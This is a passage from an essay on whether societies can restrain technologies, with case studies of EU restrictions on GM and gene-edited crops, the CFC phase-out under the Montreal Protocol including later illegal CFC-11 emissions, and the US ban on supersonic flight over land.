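American farmers lost maize exports to Spain because they planted GM varieties, but they kept planting them. Exports collapsed after 1998 because the EU had not yet approved some of these varieties, and shipments could contain traces of them. Spanish traders bought from other EU countries, Ukraine and Brazil instead, though Noisette says that 95 percent of Brazilian maize is also GM. American sales to Spain have recovered at times, and Guerrero expected them to exceed 2 million tonnes in the 2024/25 season.

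Wheat and African crops are better evidence that European attitudes discouraged planting elsewhere. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after North American farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Zambia rejected GM maize sent as food aid in 2002, during a severe food shortage. Its government cited health concerns but was also worried about exports to Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European influence helped to keep GM crops out of Africa. But African governments also had their own reasons for caution, so it is hard to say how much of the delay Europe caused.

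Whatever effect Europe's restrictions had on the spread of GM crops elsewhere is weakening. The global area planted with GM crops grew by 2.5 percent in 2025 to a record, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). China's area grew by 79 percent, Ghana began growing GM cowpeas, and several other African countries are introducing new GM maize.

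Some research did move out of Europe. In 2012 BASF announced that it would stop developing GM crops intended only for the European market and move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, because too few Europeans accepted the technology. Field trials in Spain are now rare. Guerrero, writing for the US Department of Agriculture, attributes this to rules that leave developers unsure whether they could ever sell a new crop, and expects no Spanish GM crop to reach the market within five years. The department promotes American farm exports, so it has an interest in criticizing these rules, but BASF gave much the same explanation for leaving.

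Kelly's prediction therefore holds better for laboratories than for fields. A company can move its research to North Carolina, but a farmer in Gascony who wants to grow GM maize cannot move the land. The world grows somewhat fewer GM crops than it would if Europe had welcomed them, and no evidence suggests that other countries planted more to compensate. The reduction is small compared with the world total, though, and Europe's example has not stopped other countries from growing GM crops.

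### What Europe gave up

Park and colleagues estimated in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011) that European farmers would earn between 443 and 929 million euros more a year if they could grow GM maize, cotton, soybeans, rapeseed and sugar beet wherever these suited local conditions. Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of the more than 50 billion euros the EU spends each year on farm support. This helps to explain why restraint was politically possible, since few farmers would have gone out of business without the extra income.

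Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (2022), estimated a larger benefit. They calculated that growing existing GM crops in the EU could prevent 33 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, or 7.5 percent of the emissions from European farming. Most of the reduction would come from higher yields, because farmers elsewhere would need to clear less forest if Europe produced more food on its own land.

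Both estimates depend on how many farmers would use the crops and how well the crops would perform. Spanish farmers have been free to plant MON 810 since 1998, but in 2024 they chose it for less than a fifth of their maize, partly because food companies pay more for conventional maize. An estimate based on yields can miss that price difference. The climate estimate also assumes that a better harvest in France would save forest in Brazil, and that depends on prices, trade and how well Brazil protects its forests.

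The estimates leave out some risks that opponents of GM crops would count. Organic growers can lose their premium if GM pollen reaches their fields. Noisette mentions early signs that insects are becoming resistant to MON 810's poison, and that teosinte, a wild relative of maize that could acquire the inserted gene, grows in Spanish fields. Official monitoring has so far found no evidence of harm from MON 810. These risks are a reason to watch the crop closely, but a weak reason to ban it. On economic and environmental grounds alone, Europe probably lost more than it gained, although the estimates put no value on many Europeans' wish not to eat or grow GM crops.

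### The new rules for gene-edited plants

In the 2010s plant breeders began using gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such new methods fell under existing GM law, so developers faced the same approval process that had stopped almost every earlier GM crop.

The EU changed this on 17 June 2026. Its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose own DNA breeders have edited, and plants with added DNA from species they could have been bred with conventionally. It divides these plants into two categories.

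Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. Any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such edits. Breeders may also insert longer sequences from related plants, usually only if they do not interrupt an existing gene. The total limit is 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have up to 120.

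Plants in category 1 will be exempt from GM law. A developer will have to show that a plant meets the criteria, but will not need an authorisation or a GM risk assessment. Seed bags will carry a label and a public database will list the plants, but food made from them will not need a special label. Member states will not be able to use the 2015 opt-out against these plants.

Category 2 includes all other plants that the regulation covers. They will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and governments can still ban their cultivation.

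Two traits put a plant in category 2 however small the edit. One is tolerance to herbicides, which can encourage farmers to spray more and can lead to resistant weeds. The other is production of a known insecticide, which may also kill pollinators. Nearly all GM crops worldwide have one or both traits. The regulation does not cover MON 810, because its gene comes from a bacterium, so the old law still applies to it.

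Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, but accidental traces of category 1 plants in their crops will not break the rules. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no easier route. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

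### Surrender or finer steering?

Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, describes the regulation as a defeat. In 2024 the European Parliament had wanted labels on products from gene-edited plants, published methods for detecting them and a ban on patenting them. Two years later, after an election, it accepted a text with none of these. The Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had objected that the proposal took over decisions belonging to member states, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Other critics dispute that category 1 plants are equivalent to conventional ones. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, argue that the numerical limits are not enough by themselves.

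Supporters see the regulation as a deliberate choice. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called it a "landmark decision". The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes a move towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them, which resembles limiting an aircraft's noise instead of banning flight above a certain speed.

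This case gives some support to the view that technological change is inevitable. The regulation's stated aims include making European farming more competitive, so the fear of falling behind that Ellul described played a part. Enforcement was also a problem, because a laboratory cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA, and inspectors checking imports would have had to rely on exporters' records. But the EU decided not to require such records for food, although it will require them for seed.

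"Finer steering" better describes what happened to the crops themselves. More than 25 years after the moratorium began, Europe still restricts herbicide tolerance, plants that make insecticide and genes from unrelated species, but it has relaxed its rules for smaller changes that raise fewer of the original objections. This fits Bauer's view that resistance changes a technology more often than it stops one, because breeders who want the easier rules now have a reason to work on drought or disease resistance instead of herbicide tolerance. Restraint will have delayed gene editing within the new limits by about ten years, from the 2018 ruling to 2028.

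"Surrender" is closer to the truth for people who wanted to know how breeders had made their food, or who wanted their government to be able to refuse the crops. France keeps GM maize out of its fields today, but it will have no equivalent power over category 1 maize in 2028.

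## The CFC phase-out: does restraint depend on a substitute?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, cleaned microchips and expanded plastic foam. In the mid-1980s the world made roughly a million tonnes of them a year. It now makes almost none for these purposes, because governments agreed to stop. Unlike Europe's rules, which kept a fairly new technology out of one region's fields, the CFC agreement withdrew an old technology from nearly every country.

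Such wide use makes CFCs a hard test of the irreversibility claim. Defenders of the claim can reply, as Barnett and colleagues do about nuclear power, that people gave up the technology only because they had something just as good. If that is right, industry should have had replacements before governments restricted CFCs.

### How a safe chemical destroyed ozone

Manufacturers first sold CFCs in 1928, as a coolant for refrigerators. CFCs were cheap and, unlike earlier coolants, neither poisonous nor flammable. The American company DuPont sold them as Freon. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy.

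CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all of the billion pounds released by then were still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms.

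The stratosphere also holds the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms. A free chlorine atom takes one of them and leaves ordinary oxygen, which has two. The resulting chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

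ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom that the first one used, so the cycle can repeat. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that doesn't react with ozone, so a few parts of chlorine per billion parts of air can thin the whole layer.

### From spray cans to the ozone hole

DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it campaigned against regulation, and a spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

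The first restrictions covered sprays, which were the largest use of CFCs at the time. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFC propellants, and other companies followed because customers were worried. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Substitutes were easy to find, since a pump can replace a propellant. So far, the case fits the view that restraint needs a substitute.

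The spray bans also had little lasting effect on world CFC production. It stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, when growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up the difference. European governments refused to follow the American ban, and their manufacturers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

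In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped organize a trade association to oppose this. Soon afterwards, the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. The new Reagan administration did not want more regulation, and the EPA did not adopt the proposal.

Governments kept negotiating, and in March 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a loss. It happens because ice clouds form in the very cold polar stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into ones that destroy ozone.

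Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Some still thought that natural causes might explain the hole, and conclusive evidence against CFCs came only over the following six months. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the outcome of the negotiations was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed the treaty. Britain, the most prominent opponent in Europe, had just given up the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the Community's negotiators.

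### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits how much of each chemical a country produces and how much it consumes, with consumption counted as production plus imports minus exports. Each government decides how to divide the shrinking supply among its industries, as the Protocol does not regulate refrigerators or spray cans directly. The first schedule of cuts was modest, but governments tightened it twice within five years.

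| Agreement | Target for CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 |

The treaty's trade rules deal with countries that stay out. Members may not trade CFCs, or products that contain them, with non-members. The treaty also threatened a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Under these rules, a country that stayed out would have lost its main export markets and its suppliers. Otherwise, a factory could have moved to a country that had not signed and exported from there, as Kelly's argument about bans would predict. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) cites research that credits the trade rules with solving the enforcement problem and bringing nearly every country into the treaty.

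Poorer countries objected, with reason, that industrialized countries had caused most of the damage, since they consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs. But use was growing fast in the developing world. The Protocol therefore gave countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person an extra ten years to comply. In London in 1990, richer countries also agreed to create a fund to help pay for the change. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it new money.

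The treaty also provides for its own revision. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the members can then speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, which binds all of them without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify. Governments could therefore sign a weak treaty in 1987 and strengthen it once the evidence against CFCs became conclusive.

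### How much ozone the phase-out saved

Dugoua calculates from UN data that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. Richer countries stopped almost all production by 1996, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, which also counts related chemicals, puts the phase-out at 99.5 percent.

Atmospheric scientists use computer models of a "world avoided" to estimate what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs. In the best-known version, published in 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that production would grow by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year, and people in mid-latitude cities such as Washington could get sunburn in about five minutes in summer.

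The model's growth rate is reasonable. DuPont's figures from the mid-1980s showed CFC use rising by several percent a year, with no sign of stopping. It is less plausible that governments would have done nothing for eighty years while the ozone layer disappeared. Had the Montreal talks failed, they would probably have tried again once the cause of the ozone hole was clear. The model therefore shows the damage that unlimited CFC use would have done, and the treaty can be credited with preventing only part of it.

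Estimates for nearer dates depend less on that assumption. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues calculated that without the Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013. By either estimate, CFC use fell far below what it would have been without the Protocol.

### What DuPont had in 1987

Chemists knew that the most promising replacements were molecules that resembled CFCs but had hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. CFC-12, for example, contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC), which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which does none. Inventors had patented some of these molecules in the 1930s.

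DuPont had begun looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. In a September 1986 position statement, it described several compounds that met its environmental criteria and would suit some existing uses, though not all. One of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production and could have been used in more refrigerators and air conditioners if the equipment had been redesigned.

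Manufacturers had not switched to substitutes because CFCs were cheaper. Around 1981 they expected the alternatives to cost two to five times as much, and according to Dugoua, who relies here on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, they then closed their research programmes. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." If efficiency alone decided which technologies people use, as Ellul thought, refrigerators would still use CFCs.

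In its 1986 statement, DuPont said that it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentive. It needed that time to test the compounds for toxicity, build factories and adapt its customers' equipment. Eighteen months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials still expected alternatives for the main uses to be at least five years away. So governments signed the treaty when the industry had candidate molecules and a timetable, but few products that customers could buy.

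### What DuPont wanted

In the same statement, DuPont supported an international limit on CFC emissions, after opposing regulation for more than a decade. Its scientists had modelled the effects of rising production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit also mattered. The spray ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, had not risen in more than ten years. The substitutes would be hard to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could charge more. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs.

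Customers would pay such prices only if they could no longer buy CFCs, and only governments could end those sales. DuPont also feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone again, and more strictly. Some observers have suggested that DuPont acted because its patents were expiring, but company officials denied this.

DuPont did not want the eventual ban on CFCs. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years over the ten that the EPA proposed, and in 1987 it still said publicly that the science justified a limit but not an immediate cut. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Company officials said that nobody had discussed money that week, though they knew that the report would bring tighter rules.

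DuPont then lost some of the market it had hoped to supply. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent. Congress taxed the extra profit from scarce CFCs and set a date for banning HCFC-22. DuPont helped shape the phase-out, but the phase-out was not simply DuPont's scheme.

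### Did the treaty call forth the substitutes?

Many writers have said that substitutes came first and helped bring about the treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives and so had an interest in a treaty. Economic theory gives this account some support. In standard models, countries sign an environmental agreement only when it costs them little, in which case they would have done much the same without it.

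Dugoua tested the two accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that named any of the 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Few patents or articles mentioned them before 1987, and the number of patents was not rising. After 1987, the numbers of both rose steeply.

Research of all kinds might have been growing at the time, so Dugoua compared the 14 substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene, that have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Relative to that group, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison molecules, gives smaller increases of 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. Both methods show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

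The number of patents rose gradually over several years after the treaty, as it would if companies had only just begun the research. DuPont's European rivals had suspected in 1986 that it supported limits because it had made a secret breakthrough. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, though, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable, causing a sudden spike. Worry among consumers does not explain the rise either, because patents grew about as fast for molecules that never went into consumer products.

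The study cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science. The evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole became conclusive within six months of the signing, and the increase in patents became statistically significant only in 1989. Some companies would surely have started research in 1988 even without a treaty, because they could see regulation coming. This affects how much credit the Montreal text deserves more than it affects the order of events, since either way the companies were responding to restrictions or the prospect of them. The published version of the paper, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua 2025), also rejects the view that substitutes were readily available.

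Restraint on CFCs therefore did not require a good substitute that people could already buy, but it probably did require a good prospect of one. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs by half, which Dugoua reads as roughly what the industry thought it could manage with enough research. If chemists had had no candidates at all, governments would probably have agreed to less. Once a substitute was in prospect, the restriction gave companies a reason to finish developing one. Each round of research made the next cut cheaper, which helps to explain how a 50 percent target became a complete ban in five years.

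Whether a substitute comes at a "tolerable cost" also depends on the price of the product that contains it. Suppose that a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A replacement at ten times the price adds $18, or less than 4 percent, and few buyers would notice. The substitutes were therefore affordable in a refrigerator even though they were expensive compared with CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the cost was spread thinly over many users, while the gains went to fewer than half a dozen large producers. Restraint is politically much harder when the costs fall on a few powerful companies and the benefits are spread over everybody.

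The world withdrew CFCs but kept refrigeration, so people gave up nothing important. The phase-out therefore shows that a widely used technology can be withdrawn, but not that a society could give up the service it provides.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is the CFC that manufacturers used most for insulating foam. By 2010 every country had reported ending production. Old buildings and refrigerators still leak the gas, but the leaks should shrink as the foam ages or goes to landfill, and the amount in the air should fall at a fairly predictable rate.

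In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. A sudden increase in leaks from old foam was unlikely, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

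The researchers also had a rough idea of where the emissions came from. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which indicated that the source was in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases that typically come from eastern Asia.

Within weeks, *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found people in the Chinese foam industry who admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. China was also cutting the supply of one of those alternatives, an HCFC, under the same treaty, which may have made CFC-11 more tempting. Thirty years after Montreal, some manufacturers still preferred the banned chemical, so keeping CFCs off the market depended on the law, and they came back where inspectors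 were not looking.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues estimated how much of the global increase came from China, which interviews could not show. They used measurements from two stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind blew from eastern China, the instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11, and after 2012 the spikes at the Korean station got taller. The researchers traced the air back to its origin with weather models and concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

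The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers, though it disputed that there were enough of them to explain the measurements. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly the level before the increase, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

The episode is evidence that people will cheat on a global ban and that others can catch them. The extra emissions equaled little more than 1 percent of the CFCs the world produced each year in the 1980s. The illegal production must have been several times larger than the emissions, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first and leaks out over decades. Even so, the cheating was small compared with what the ban had prevented.

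Detection depended partly on luck. CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere and has no natural source, so scientists can measure a small excess from the other side of the world. They still took about five years to notice the increase. They could trace part of it to a region because two stations happened to be downwind, but nobody has firmly located the rest, since many parts of the world have no station nearby.

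Governments have not closed this gap. At their meeting in November 2026 they discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

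### The harm that the substitutes did

HCFCs still contain some chlorine, so the treaty's members always regarded them as a temporary measure and later scheduled their phase-out too. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By the early 1990s some car industry executives were already worried about the warming effect of the HFC they were putting into air conditioners.

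By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the banned chemicals and more people were buying air conditioners. That October, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Protocol to cover them. The Kigali Amendment requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85 percent in the 2040s. HFCs were the first group of chemicals covered by the treaty that do not deplete ozone.

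The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Without the amendment, emissions were on course to almost triple between 2020 and 2050. The Secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100 if countries meet targets that are still twenty years away.

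The harm from HFCs does not make the CFC phase-out a mistake, even for the climate, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) calls it well established that the Protocol has greatly reduced the warming caused by ozone-depleting substances. But the history shows that a substitute can bring a new problem, as Ellul expected of techniques in general. Governments took nearly thirty years to get from the first chemical to the second replacement. They could do it because the treaty, its fund and its scientific panels still existed when the new problem arose.

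Verification remains difficult. HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. Scientists measure more of it in the air than countries' reports can account for. In November 2026 the treaty's members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery is slow because the gases already in the air last for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies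 stayed in place.

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the next assessment's core report. The executive summary is already out.

The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million from 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The scientists say that the hole would have been even larger without the cut in ozone-destroying chemicals, and that the ozone layer is still on course to recover later this century.

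The more serious threat to that timetable is an exemption in the treaty. Companies may still make CFCs and similar chemicals as "feedstock", or raw material for other products, including some plastics and HFCs. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of this feedstock would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could together postpone recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

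Unlike the foam makers in Shandong, the companies that use feedstock are not breaking any rules. Governments could end the exemption, as they closed earlier gaps, but they would again be restricting chemicals that some manufacturers do not yet know how to replace.

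## Supersonic flight over land: does a ban last when the technology improves?

Supersonic aircraft fly faster than sound, and people below can hear a loud bang called a sonic boom. Since 1973 the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying that fast over its territory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, now wants to repeal the ban, because in some conditions an aircraft can fly supersonically without its boom reaching the ground.

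Supersonic flight is a better test than CFCs of Kelly's claim that bans only postpone a technology, because nobody found a comparable improvement that made CFCs harmless to release.

### What a sonic boom is

A moving aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbances spread at the speed of sound. They travel ahead of an aircraft flying slower than sound, but a faster aircraft overtakes them, and they pile up into shock waves, which are almost instantaneous jumps in pressure. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the shock waves from different parts of the aircraft usually merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder.

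A sonic boom follows an aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, not only at the moment it reaches that speed, so everyone under the route hears the boom in turn.

A Mach number gives an aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Engineers often measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the brief rise in air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, produced about 2 psf at Mach 2, according to *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026). That is only a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the rise happens within a few milliseconds.

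A single supersonic flight over land disturbs far more people than it carries. In the main American test, researchers interviewed people up to 16 miles from the flight path. If the boom is a nuisance up to that distance on either side, a 2,500-mile flight across the United States would affect 80,000 square miles. At the average population density of 1970, about five million people would hear the boom, while the plane would carry perhaps a hundred passengers, who could each save a few hours.

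### Six months of booms in Oklahoma City

In the early 1960s the American government wanted a supersonic airliner and needed to know whether the public would tolerate the noise. From February to July 1964, military aircraft flew over Oklahoma City eight times a day, producing 1,253 sonic booms. The FAA had not asked the city's residents or elected officials, according to Slate (2014), although the Chamber of Commerce celebrated the choice with a dinner.

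Paul Borsky of the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago ran the survey. As Borsky (1965) explains in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, interviewers spoke to almost 3,000 adults three times each. They presented the interviews as a general survey about life in the area, so that people would not exaggerate their feelings about the booms. They also asked whether people could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely.

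| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path (psf) | Seriously annoyed | Could not accept eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 | 37% | Under 10% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 19% |
| Final 7 weeks | 1.60 | 56% | 27% |

Borsky concluded, correctly, that the overwhelming majority could accept the booms, but the share who could not had roughly tripled in six months. Borsky thought annoyance had grown mainly because the booms had become louder, and perhaps partly because people were tired of them. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the booms grew louder over the same months. If weariness was the main cause, opposition would have kept growing had the booms continued after July.

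The results probably understate how strongly other cities would have objected, because almost a third of residents had a personal or family connection with aviation and the aircraft never flew at night. Opinions also depended heavily on what people believed about the airliner and the booms. Among those who thought that a supersonic airliner was essential, that local booms were necessary and that the booms did not damage property, 92 percent could accept the booms at the end, compared with 57 percent of those who believed the opposite on all three points.

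More than 40 percent of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes. Engineers found no significant damage to the instrumented test houses, but Novak (2026), in *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*, writes that military aircraft did shatter windows and break dishes in the 1960s. Fewer than 5 percent of residents complained to the FAA. The agency still received 12,389 calls and letters, according to News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study*. Most people didn't know where to complain, and only 14 percent thought complaining had a good chance of achieving anything.

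### How Congress and the FAA stopped it

The complaints had an effect, though some people had expected them to be useless. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which bought newspaper advertisements and published a handbook against the airliner. Conservation groups joined the campaign. Some opponents worried about noise around airports, and others feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer, three years before Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs. Economists asked why taxpayers should finance an aircraft for wealthy travellers.

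That last objection mattered because the government was paying for most of the development of the American airliner, the Boeing 2707. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes the Oklahoma City tests as a major cause of the events that ended commercial supersonic flight over the United States.

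Congress had not banned anything, so Boeing could have continued with private money, but no investors came forward to replace the government. The vote was still a deliberate decision to give up a technology that the President and a powerful industry wanted. Boeing would have built its prototypes if a few more senators had supported the program.

The FAA proposed the ban in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. The rule prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 in the United States without a special permit. The FAA explained that it wanted to protect people from sonic booms and did not object to speed itself. It limited speed because researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms in flight. The FAA also said that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it offered the permits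 partly so that somebody could demonstrate this.

In 1978 the FAA extended the protection to the coasts. Concorde had been flying across the Atlantic to American airports, and some of its sonic booms reached land by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Pilots had to keep these booms away from the shore too.

Canada, West Germany and Switzerland were among the countries that also prohibited civil supersonic flight over land. British Airways tried to run Concorde to Singapore, but Malaysia objected to the noise and India would not allow supersonic flights over its territory. The airline gave up the route in 1980. Manufacturers therefore could not get around the American rule simply by selling their aircraft for use over land elsewhere.

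### How much of the failure was due to cost

Airlines had begun to lose interest in Concorde before the American ban took effect. They had taken out options to buy more than 70 Concordes, but in January 1973, two months before the FAA adopted its rule, Pan Am and TWA let their options go, and nearly all the other airlines followed. Pan Am said Concorde had a shorter range than the new wide-bodied jets, carried less and cost more to run, so fares would have to be much higher. Oil prices roughly quadrupled the following winter, which made Concorde even less attractive because it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet.

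Despite the timing, the ban may still have played some part. The airlines had known about the FAA's proposal for almost three years, and they could guess that Concorde would be useless between New York and Los Angeles. Pan Am's complaint about running costs would also have mattered less if Concorde could have flown at supersonic speed on more routes, because an expensive aircraft has to spend as much time as possible flying at the speed passengers pay extra for.

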